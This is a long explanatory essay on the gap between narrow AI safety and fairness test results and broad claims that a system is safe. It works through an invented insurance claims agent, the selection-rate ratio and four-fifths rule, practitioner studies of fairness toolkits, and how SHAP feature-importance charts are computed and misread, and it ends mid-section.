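# What AI safety tests measure, and what the companies that rely on them think they measure

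## From a test result to the claim that an agent is safe

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over several steps and uses tools to act. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, it can send a message, change a record or make a payment. The deployer is the organization that uses the agent in its own business or with its own customers or staff, whether or not it built the system. Many deployers buy their agents, so most of what they know about an agent's safety comes from the seller's statements and any test results the seller shares.

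Those results come from a few common methods. A toolkit is packaged software that computes fairness scores, explanations or test results for an AI system. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the scorer is often a second language model, called a "model judge". In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. Assurance is the broader work of using evidence and argument to give others good reason to rely on a system. Assurance theater is checking that makes people confident in a system but could not show them if their confidence were undeserved.

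Each method yields a narrow result, such as a ratio, a chart, a percentage, or a list of weaknesses. "Tested for safety" is a much broader claim, which somebody has to infer from these results.

### A claims agent and its six pieces of evidence

The case that runs through all the sections is invented. An insurer buys an agent that handles claims. The agent consults a separate model that scores each claim for fraud, and it may pay up to $500 unaided. The seller says that the agent was "independently tested for safety" and supplies six items:

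- a fairness report on the fraud-scoring model that the agent calls;
- a feature-importance chart for that model, which ranks its inputs by how much they contribute to its scores;
- a 97% pass rate on 1,000 safety prompts, scored by a model judge;
- a result of no unauthorized payment in 300 simulated claims;
- a report on two weeks of red teaming, with no critical finding left open;
- a certificate.

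Even if all six items are accurate, the insurer will find it hard to work out what they show together. Two of them, for example, describe only the fraud model and would be the same if the agent paid every claimant twice.

### The chain from construct to claim

The insurer wants to know about safety, which nobody can observe directly. Social scientists call such a thing a construct. A tester picks a metric, the number a tool computes to stand for the construct. Running the tool on a particular system gives a result, a reader interprets the result, and somebody turns that interpretation into a public claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a similar but shorter path from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and a claim. Adding the reader's interpretation is worthwhile because a good deal goes wrong at that step.

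No single number can capture everything that safety in a claims agent might cover, such as paying only what the policy allows, keeping medical records private, not rejecting valid claims, and not letting a claimant talk it into a payment. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat the evaluation of generative AI as a social science measurement problem and want testers to write down an explicit definition before they build anything. Their example is text that demeans social groups. A tester would first say which groups and which definition, then list observable signs, such as equating a group with an animal, and then decide who or what will count those signs. A tester who skips the definition still makes all these choices, but makes them within the scoring procedure, where outsiders can hardly argue with them. "Unauthorized payment" in the seller's file also relies on an unstated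 definition. It could mean any payment above $500, or it could also include a $300 payment on a claim that the policy excludes.

Designers of safety benchmarks often give little support for the step from a test result to a claim of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the benchmarks it surveyed ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. It also found that 68% rely on isolated single-turn interactions, meaning one message and one reply, which are quite different from an agent working through a claim in twenty steps.

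Reports of test results tend to leave out the procedure that connects the metric to the result. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated five safety benchmarks into prompts and scorers and ran every combination on 13 open-source models. When the models answered the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe. The scorer from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe. A percentage without its scorer is therefore close to meaningless, and that includes the seller's 97%, which counts passes instead of failures.

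A result also covers only the system under test, which is the exact combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and data that the testers ran. If the insurer connects the agent to a different payment tool or raises the $500 limit, it is no longer using the system they tested.

Readers lose the qualifications attached to a test result. For example, HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one normalized score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read this average as a measurement of model safety, although safety decisions often depend on more specific claims that a single score cannot support. Other readers don't know how to interpret a score at all. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose job includes checking whether language-model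 systems demean or misrepresent social groups. One complained that after running a measurement tool "you end up with a number", and then have to decide at what point the number becomes a problem.

Harvey and colleagues also use an unusual definition of validity, under which a valid instrument meaningfully measures "what stakeholders think it measures". By that definition, a tool can compute exactly what its designers intended and still be invalid if the people relying on it think it computes something else.

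Public statements about a test result usually leave out its scope. "No unauthorized payment in 300 simulated claims" becomes "tested for safety", and the reader can no longer tell how many claims there were, that they were simulated, or which kind of failure the testers were looking for. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that when a rule requires evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence, developers also keep a lot of discretion over the prompts, scorers and thresholds behind the final claim. All of this can happen when the seller is honest, because it is easy to believe that a good score means one's own model is good. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), a study of 30 machine-learning practitioners, one participant warned colleagues against the reasoning "My metric is good, so my model is good".

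### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a metric captures the construct it is taken to represent. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from psychology, education and political science to the study of fairness in computer systems. One of the paper's examples is rating a teacher.

Nobody can directly observe how effective a teacher is, so many US school districts have used "value-added" models to infer it from changes in students' test scores. Effectiveness is the construct, and the model's score is the metric. One New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teaching very probably didn't change that much, so the change in score presumably had another cause.

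Strictly speaking, a swing like this is a failure of reliability, which is whether measuring the same thing twice gives roughly the same number. A steady score can be wrong as well. Had the teacher scored 50 in both years, it would still be an open question whether test scores capture good teaching. Jacobs and Wallach break that question into seven aspects, which look like this when applied to the teacher:

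| Aspect of validity | What to ask about the teacher's score |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look plausible to people who know the school? |
| Content | Does it cover everything that belongs to good teaching, and only that? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it partly track something else, such as the students' family income? |
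| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes that the model did not use, such as how the students do later? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about what makes teaching effective? |
| Consequential | What happens once a district acts on it? |

Value-added scores do badly on several of these. One fifth-grade teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents. Researchers found that one widely used model consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white students, special education students and English language learners. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these scores reflect existing inequalities than that better teachers avoid those schools. Once districts tied jobs and money to the scores, some teachers began teaching to the test, so using the metric changed what it was supposed to measure.

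Jacobs and Wallach write that "construct validity is always a matter of degree", so the useful question for an insurer is how much evidence supports a given use of a score. Wallach and colleagues argue that testers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context, so evidence that a safety benchmark works for a general chatbot does not automatically apply to an agent with access to a bank account. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

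People also disagree about what some constructs mean, and fairness is the standard example. Two analysts with different views of fair treatment can compute different fairness metrics for the same fraud model and reach opposite verdicts without either making a calculation error. Jacobs and Wallach say that such disputes are about values and that people should openly treat them that way. They also warn against labeling a system "fair" because it satisfies one definition, since others may then adopt the system without looking further. Labeling an agent "safe" seems open to the same objection.

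### How researchers study the readers

To learn what people take a toolkit's output to mean, researchers have to ask them or watch them, because the code shows only what the toolkit computes. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners, most of which rely on what people say about their work. Interviews were used in 106 studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry (explained below), and two ran controlled experiments.

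In a typical interview study, the researcher works from a prepared list of topics but follows up on whatever comes up. Harvey and colleagues asked each participant to walk through a real example of measuring harm, and only then raised specific difficulties. Afterwards, the researchers label passages in the transcripts and group the labels into themes. Interviews are good for learning about people's reasons and office politics, but weaker for learning what people do, since participants forget, tidy up their stories, or can't talk. Some of Harvey and colleagues' participants declined to answer certain questions because of confidentiality agreements. It helps to give participants a task, as Balayn and colleagues did with medical datasets containing deliberately planted problems. They asked about participants' experience with fairness only after the tasks, to avoid prompting them to think about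 it.

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they use a tool, so the researcher hears misunderstandings as they happen. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) used this method with 11 industry practitioners.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied tools that explain a model's predictions. They used contextual inquiry, which means watching and questioning people while they do realistic work. They first interviewed six data scientists about what commonly goes wrong in their jobs, then built those problems into a dataset about people's incomes. For example, they imitated careless handling of missing values by replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age. Eleven other data scientists then got the data, a trained model and an explanation tool, and answered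 questions about them. Having planted the faults, the researchers knew what a careful reader ought to notice. One participant saw the spike at 38, admitted to not knowing the cause, and concluded that it "makes sense".

Ethnographers spend longer inside an organization, observing its ordinary work. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) ("RAI" is responsible AI), researchers shadowed governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions at a technology organization over several months in 2023. They recorded about 22 hours of observation and took more than 50 pages of notes. They had hoped to improve the organization's templates, checklists and audit processes, but found that practitioners' resistance to engaging with them at all was the more pressing problem. An interviewer with a list of questions about checklists could easily have missed this.

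Studies like these usually involve between 11 and 30 people. One well-documented case is enough to establish that a trained person using a real tool can misread it in a particular way, and the transcript will often show why. Many researchers stop recruiting at "saturation", when further sessions no longer turn up anything new. Saturation is a sensible test of whether they have found the range of problems, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is.

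A sample of eleven is too small to show how common a misreading is among practitioners. Suppose eight of eleven participants misread a chart. Even if the eleven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all practitioners who would misread it would be about 39% to 94%. Participants in these studies are never a random sample. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 people and got one interview. They suspect that their participants lean toward people who had run into trouble with the tools, and they say their findings cannot show how common such trouble is.

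A high score on a validated test doesn't always mean what its readers think it means. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people read model outputs, screened volunteers with a validated test of AI literacy and received 400 high-scoring responses. Interviews revealed that most of these participants knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers recruited again through more trusted channels and ended up with 23 people.

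A survey can come closer to measuring frequency, and Kaur and colleagues followed their eleven sessions with one that yielded 197 usable responses. Its results still depend on who chooses to answer. The pool of participants is also narrow. About 80% of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from the United States, and only nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia. Most of the participants described here build or evaluate models for a living, so these studies don't show how a claims manager deciding whether to buy an agent would read the seller's six items.

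## Reading a fairness score

The first item in the seller's file is the fairness report on the fraud-scoring model. A toolkit usually generates reports like this, and a buyer may see little more than the last line, giving a ratio of 0.98, a threshold of 0.80 and the word "pass". The insurer has to find out which two numbers the toolkit divided to get 0.98 before it can decide how much weight to give the pass.

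### What the toolkits compute

Most research on fairness toolkits looks at Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), two code libraries for data scientists. Microsoft Research started Fairlearn, which an open-source community now maintains. IBM developed AIF360, which offers more than 70 fairness metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias.

To get a fairness score, the user gives the software the model's decisions, the correct answers (if known) and a "sensitive feature", such as sex or age band, that sorts people into groups. The software computes a statistic for each group and compares the results. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial that uses Fairlearn, divides the metrics into three families. The first compares how often the model selects people from each group, the second how often it makes mistakes, and the third calibration, which is whether a given score from the model means the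 same thing in every group.

The best-known metric in the first family is the selection-rate ratio, which Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* calls the demographic parity ratio:

$$\text{selection-rate ratio} = \frac{\min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}{\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}$$

Here $A$ is the person's group, and $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model gave the person the outcome the user is counting, such as a job interview. The formula divides the lowest group rate by the highest, so a score of 1 means all groups get the outcome equally often. Other tools call much the same number "disparate impact" or the "impact ratio".

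A common metric from the second family is the difference in false-positive rates. In fraud detection, a false positive is an honest claim that the model flags as fraud:

$$\text{FPR difference} = \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$$

$Y=0$ means that the claim was honest, and $\hat{Y}=1$ now means that the model flagged it. A difference of 0 means that honest people are equally likely to be flagged in every group. The selection-rate ratio doesn't use $Y$, so a toolkit can compute it without data on whether the decisions were correct.

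### Where the four-fifths threshold comes from

The 0.80 comes from US employment policy. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued guidelines on tests for selecting employees. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence that the test disadvantages that group. The employer can then try to show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business.

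The threshold was therefore a way to decide which tests deserved a closer look. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and is crude enough to flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists made matters worse by writing the rule into popular toolkits without its legal context.

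Two software makers describe the same ratio very differently. Documentation from Fiddler, a commercial vendor, calls disparate impact "the only legal metric available" and gives the 80% threshold. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* reminds readers that "common usage does not imply correct usage" and calls the four-fifths rule, which uses the same threshold, "one very common misuse".

According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, and in its 2026 agenda it projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also relies on impact ratios. But the insurer's model isn't used to select employees, so a ratio above 0.80 would give the insurer no legal protection under the guidelines, whether or not the EEOC rescinds its part.

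### One model with two verdicts

Suppose the seller tested the fraud model on 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and that we know which claims were fraudulent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 45 | 25 |
| Flagged but honest | 55 | 95 |
| Cleared | 900 | 880 |
| Clearance rate | 90% | 88% |
| Honest claims flagged | 55 of 950 (5.8%) | 95 of 950 (10.0%) |
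| Fraudulent claims caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The seller's ratio is 0.88 divided by 0.90, or 0.98, which is above 0.80. But an honest claimant in group B is about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. The difference in false-positive rates is 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

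The ratio looks good because two kinds of error partly cancel out. The model flags 40 more honest claims in group B than in group A, and 20 fewer fraudulent ones. The totals therefore differ by only 20 flags, and the clearance rate depends only on the total. If the model had flagged 100 honest claims in group B and missed every fraudulent one, the ratio would have been a perfect 1.00.

The threshold is also very lenient when a model clears most people. If the model clears 90% of claims in group A, it flags 100 of every 1,000, and the ratio falls below 0.80 only if it flags more than 280 of every 1,000 in group B.

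The score also depends on which outcome the user counts. Programmers often code fraud as 1, in which case the toolkit compares the rates of flagged claims and gives 0.10 divided by 0.12, or 0.83, which still narrowly passes. If the model had flagged 130 claims in group B, the ratio would have been 0.77 for flags and 0.97 for clearances, so the seller could have reported either a failure or an easy pass for the same decisions.

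The insurer should not ignore the ratio and rely only on the false-positive rates. A model that clears every claim has a false-positive rate of zero in both groups and a clearance ratio of 1.00, but it catches no fraud. A low selection-rate ratio is also not always a sign of bad treatment. If group B had 100 fraudulent claims and group A had 50, a perfect model would flag exactly those claims. The ratio of flags would be 0.50, a clear failure, even though the model had flagged no honest people. The toolkit's users have to decide whether a model should select groups equally often or make mistakes about them equally often, which is partly a question about values.

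Calculating error rates also requires knowing which claims are fraudulent, which is hard for an insurer to establish. Suppose the insurer investigates only the claims that the model flags. It never discovers the 5 fraudulent claims that the model cleared in group A or the 25 that it cleared in group B, so it records them as honest. According to those records, the model caught all 45 frauds in group A and all 25 in group B. The gap between the true detection rates, 90% and 50%, doesn't appear in the records because the model's decisions determined which frauds the insurer found.

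A disaggregated evaluation measures a model's performance separately for each group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that when selection has distorted the data, such an evaluation may be invalid unless the evaluators state what they assume about how the distortion arose. It also argues that even with representative data, equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness if the data reflect existing disparities between groups. The paper recommends that evaluators state their assumptions about causes and do further analysis to control for these problems.

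The most useful things for an insurer to request are probably the numbers of honest and fraudulent claims the model flagged and cleared in each group, and an explanation of how anyone determined which claims were fraudulent. With these counts, eight in total for two groups, the insurer can calculate all the ratios and differences described above, including the ones the seller left out.

### How the tool changes the problem

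A data scientist could work all of this out by thinking about it. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* tested whether practitioners do by giving them a realistic task. The 11 people who finished had an average of three years of machine-learning experience. All had run into fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit.

Before the interview, participants received data on about 650 students in Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to predict which of them needed extra tutoring. During the hour-long interview, they explored Fairlearn and AIF360 for about half an hour, chose one, and tried to assess and improve their model with it, thinking aloud throughout.

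Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to deal with bias by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address. "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it," one explained. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness", and it often fails because other features can act as proxies that carry much of the same information. For example, an insurer that deletes ethnicity but keeps the postcode may have changed very little. None of the seven considered proxies. Deleting the feature from the test data as well would be worse, because the toolkit could then no longer compare the groups.

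The toolkits also influenced which problem participants chose to solve. Seven had set up the task as regression, predicting a number such as a student's grade. Both toolkits offered better support for classification, which sorts students into categories such as "needs tutoring" and "doesn't". Five of the seven switched to classification. One said it was "easier this way" to follow Fairlearn's example. Only two participants in the whole study objected to changing the problem to fit the software.

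The switch requires a cutoff, and a student one point below it then counts the same as a student ten points below it. A fraud model has a similar cutoff, and the table above describes the model's flags at one score. If the agent asks claimants for extra documents at a lower score, the insurer has no fairness result for that decision.

When writing code, most participants copied it from the tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive feature. Copying examples is normal in programming, and the study's short time limit may explain some of this behavior. But participants said they would work the same way in their jobs, and in the accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

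Seventy-one people started that survey, 56 completed at least one section and 21 reached the end, so each question has between 21 and 56 answers. People who care about fairness probably stayed longest. Even so, only 5 of the 31 people who answered a question about their employer's process for fairness said their employer had a defined one.

The survey also hints at how toolkit output reaches buyers. Twenty-two of 24 respondents said that demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. One wanted toolkits to produce "scorecards that can be shared with external stakeholders like customers and investors". In the interviews, a participant who was uneasy about not seeing what Fairlearn was doing relaxed as soon as a dashboard appeared. Several others thought such charts would help them persuade managers. These are reasonable wishes, but a scorecard from someone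 who copied the example code would look just as professional as one from someone who had thought hard about the metric.

### A checkbox, or a first lesson

The think-aloud participants were all new to toolkits, so experience might solve the problem. Balayn and colleagues compared practitioners with and without that experience. Of their 30 participants, 10 had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness, 11 had already used Fairlearn, and 9 had used AIF360. Everyone worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The newcomers then had a tutorial on one toolkit and did a second task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

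The researchers judged that 12 of the 30 practitioners took the toolkits at face value. These 12 either ran all the available metrics without considering what they meant, or declared the model satisfactory once some metric, often chosen arbitrarily, reached a certain value. They included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with somewhat more experience, and two of the eleven with a lot. More experienced practitioners were less likely to do this, though with groups this small the trend could be partly chance. One participant reasoned that "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it". This person trusted the toolkit to calculate its metrics correctly, which is usually fine, but hadn't considered whether they were the right metrics to use.

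The paper's title comes from another participant's remark that "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". More than half of the experienced practitioners expressed similar worries, for instance that people would misuse metrics whose definitions they didn't know.

The same interviews also give good reasons to use toolkits. Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about algorithmic fairness. Afterwards they talked, though sometimes superficially, about unfair outputs and about trade-offs between accuracy and different fairness metrics. Experienced users said that toolkits saved time and helped them talk to business colleagues. One thought the greatest benefit was that seeing so many options made people realize how difficult fairness is.

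It is hard to say how much of the newcomers' improvement came from the software, because they had also just spent about an hour answering a researcher's questions about harm. One said the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. The practitioners who chose metrics to suit the case tended to have learned about fairness from researchers or from colleagues in other disciplines. Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that toolkits made anyone think either more or less about questions of harm that the metrics don't cover, such as whether the hospital should be making this prediction at all.

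Unlike these practitioners, the insurer reads results that somebody else produced. Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fairness in Practice*, studied something closer to that situation. They had 20 machine-learning practitioners make important decisions in a simulated scenario, using toolkit results that the researchers had prepared. The toolkits were "incredibly impactful on users' decision-making", but the presentation of the results needed much improvement. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that the toolkits included Aequitas and Google's TensorFlow Fairness Indicators, and that the practitioners' feedback led to calls for better usability and support for more types of model. Results that are influential but hard to read seem bad for a buyer.

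### Who chooses the metric and the groups

Teams make some of the most important choices before anyone uses a toolkit. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied 33 practitioners in ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team, then led workshops in which seven of the teams planned a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. The teams had to decide what good performance meant, which groups to compare and where to get the data.

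One team built a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted the strictest model, while the business side didn't want one that flagged nearly every client. The dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view". Its technical manager said that "in our case the customer defines what is the best metric". The customers were the money-transfer companies, and nobody had asked the people whose payments the system might wrongly block. When the workshop turned to fairness, the team could not settle on a metric without going back to the same customers.

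In the invented case, the insurer is the customer. If the seller's report uses clearance rates, that may be because an earlier customer cared mostly about how many claims went through without delay. An insurer that wants to protect honest claimants should say so before the seller runs the test.

Teams also chose groups for practical reasons. They considered how severe a harm would be, but few had a way to learn this from the people affected. They also prioritized groups for which they already had data, problems that looked easy to fix, failures that might embarrass the company, and important markets. One team mentioned British English speakers because it could quickly improve the product for them, although other groups are more likely to suffer from bad language technology. Privacy rules often kept teams from collecting demographic data, so several considered asking their own employees for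 it. A fairness report may cover only two groups because those were the only ones for which the team had data.

Many teams don't use explicit fairness metrics. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, found that only a few participants did. The rest split almost evenly between those with few or no fairness metrics and those who used ordinary performance metrics instead. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025) found that 11 practitioners who work on recommendation systems at large technology companies relied more on intuitive metrics than on academic ones.

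The insurance example shows why overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness score. Across both groups, the fraud model classifies 91% of claims correctly and a model that cleared everyone would classify 95% correctly, but neither figure shows how the groups compare.

The toolkits give little help with this kind of negotiation. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) examines who was supposed to do the work, and how, in 27 AI ethics toolkits, a broader category that includes worksheets and card decks as well as code. Many of the toolkits called for involving affected communities and other outsiders, but few explained how to find those people or what to do if they disagreed with management. Most of the support was for technical work by individual data scientists or small teams, whom the toolkit designers imagined as having the power to change the product. Only one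 toolkit offered resources to help workers organize and gain such power.

Wong and colleagues read documents rather than observing users, so their analysis shows what the designers expected, not what happened in offices. Still, those expectations fit poorly with the fraud team that Madaio and colleagues describe, where the engineer who ran the numbers did not decide which ones counted.

### Can better documentation and design fix this?

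Toolkit developers can reply that they have already explained the limits. The AIF360 documentation, as quoted by Wong and colleagues, states that the toolkit's metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". IBM recommends the toolkit only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected groups. Fairlearn's developers go further in the current guide's chapter on fairness in machine learning. They describe fairness as an unobservable construct and explain construct validity, using teacher effectiveness as another example. A user who read the chapter carefully would already know most of what this section says about the ratio.

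Wong and colleagues also quote documentation from a less careful toolkit maker, whose "Bias Report" "will evaluate the current model as fair" if all the fairness metrics come out fair.

Where the warnings exist, they have had limited success. The think-aloud participants had the documentation open, but most went straight to the example code. Balayn and colleagues observe that practitioners did not always seem to take notice of the warnings already in Fairlearn. Both studies date from 2022 or earlier, so they can't show how people would respond to the current guide. But a developer looking for a quick solution has little reason to read a chapter on measurement theory, even if it is well written.

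The more promising reply is that designers can put help where users will see it. Researchers have proposed warnings that appear when a user makes a common mistake, worked examples for particular industries, training before first use, and checklists. These ideas respond to a long-standing complaint. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found, through 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, that researchers' tools often didn't match the problems that product teams had.

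Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built FairAware, a dashboard that includes much of this help and shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to different groups. They designed it with human-resources (HR) staff and revised it after a pilot. It has traffic-light colors, a one-sentence explanation of each metric that appears when the user hovers over a number, and a page of examples. The readers were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, who are closer to an insurance claims manager than the data scientists in the other studies are.

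After a tutorial of about nine minutes, the 70 participants spent about 17 minutes on three tasks. In the first, they chose an attribute and read the most disadvantaged group off the screen, which 42 did correctly. Many of the others gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and only four named the wrong group.

Participants understood much less about what they were reading. Their median score on a test of understanding rose only from 40% before the tasks to 43% after. Test scores did not predict who would find the disadvantaged group. The only significant predictor was time spent on the task. The 28 participants who named the explanation page as one of the most helpful parts of the dashboard scored no better on the test than everyone else.

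People's confidence that they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26). It correlated much more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness metrics (0.51), and that feeling of familiarity was also only weakly correlated with test scores (0.20). HR employees scored no better than job seekers. A manager who has seen many fairness reports may therefore feel confident about the next one without being any better at reading it.

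The 43% calls for some caution. The researchers had to write their own test because no validated one existed, and 72% of the points involved FairAware's overall score, a weighted average that users can change by moving sliders. Participants saw invented data in a single online session, with nothing at stake. The study also didn't include a plainer dashboard for comparison, so the design may well have helped.

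Even specialists can misread these numbers. By the definition Verheyden and colleagues give, an impact ratio below 0.8 is suspicious. Yet later in the same paper, they warn that a high ratio points to unfairness and that some people wrongly take it as a sign of fairness.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension checks into the dashboard, such as asking whether the fairness score would go up or down if one group's result got worse. The insurer could try something similar at no cost. Before anyone relies on the 0.98, the person presenting it could explain that the ratio would stay the same if the model flagged 20 more honest claimants and 20 fewer fraudsters in group B.

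## Reading an explanation of a model's decision

The second item in the seller's file is a chart that ranks the fraud model's inputs by importance. Suppose it puts claim amount first, late reporting second and postcode near the bottom. A claims manager could easily conclude that the model uses sensible inputs and makes little use of where people live. Whether the chart supports that conclusion depends on how the software calculated the length of each bar.

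Charts like this often come from SHAP, a free software package. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method it is based on. SHAP explains one prediction at a time. It takes the difference between the claim's score and the model's average score and divides it among the inputs, which data scientists call features.

### How SHAP divides up a score

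Take a fraud model with only two features, whether the claimant reported late and the claimant's postcode. One particular claim gets a score of 0.40. To explain it, the software also needs the scores the model would give with one or both features unknown:

| Known features of the claim | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Late reporting only | 0.20 |
| Postcode only | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.40 |

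Together the features raise the score by 0.30, but how much each one contributes depends on which we add first. If we add late reporting first, it contributes 0.10 and postcode then contributes 0.20. If we add postcode first, it contributes 0.06 and late reporting then contributes 0.24. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP takes the average. Late reporting gets (0.10 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.17, and postcode gets (0.20 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.13.

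The general rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players wins together:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, so with two features it is always one half. With 20 features there are about a million groups, so the software usually has to approximate.

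Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive way to assign credit that has three properties. The credits sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit doesn't fall. These are good reasons to divide the credit this way, but they don't make the result easy to interpret. In the example, the two features together add 0.14 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP gives half of that to each. Someone who sees 0.13 next to "postcode" can't tell that postcode alone adds only 0.06, or that the rest appears only when the claim is also late.

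The credits also depend on which claims the software uses to fill in an unknown value. A fraud model normally needs a postcode to produce a score, so when the postcode is treated as unknown, the software fills in postcodes from other claims and averages the results. If it used only claims from the same postcode, and late reporting were as common there as elsewhere, the starting score would be 0.16 instead of 0.10. Late reporting would get the whole increase of 0.24, and postcode would get zero. The model and the claim would be the same as before, but a seller could truthfully present a chart on which postcode has no importance.

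*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026; "XAI" is explainable AI) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features, and found that some rank the same features quite differently. A common shortcut is to treat the features as independent, so the software can generate claims that could hardly exist, such as one for a flooded basement in a tenth-floor apartment.

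### From one claim to a ranking

The seller's chart covers all the claims at once, which SHAP was not designed to do. The package gets its ranking by averaging the sizes of the credits over the whole dataset, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) call such rankings "makeshift" in *Summarize with Caution*. They interviewed ten developers experienced with explanation tools, and all ten used these rankings in their work, including to tell other people what a model had learned.

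Averages can hide a feature that matters a great deal to a few people. Suppose postcode adds 0.30 to the score of one claim in twenty and almost nothing to the rest, so its average effect is about 0.015. If the claim amount moves every score by 0.02, it ranks above postcode, even though the claim amount probably never changes a decision and postcode may decide 5% of them. Okeson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts people's incomes. Capital gains ranked third by average effect but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much lower average effect but was in the top three for 34%.

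Seven of the ten developers came back for a second interview, in which they saw one model's features ranked in four different ways. They became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. Five of the seven talked about looking into features whose rank changed from one chart to another, to find odd behavior or errors in the data. They also worried about the time it would take. One said that people under pressure in industry might "just not explore these other things".

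### Cause, fairness and correctness

A SHAP chart describes how a model arrives at its scores. People often have a different question, and they can easily mistake the chart for an answer to it.

The chart doesn't show what causes fraud. A large credit for late reporting means the model gives late claims higher scores, perhaps because past investigators were more suspicious of them. The chart also doesn't directly show how the score would change if the facts were different. In the example, hiding the late reporting lowers the score by 0.24, from 0.40 to 0.16, but its credit on the chart is 0.17.

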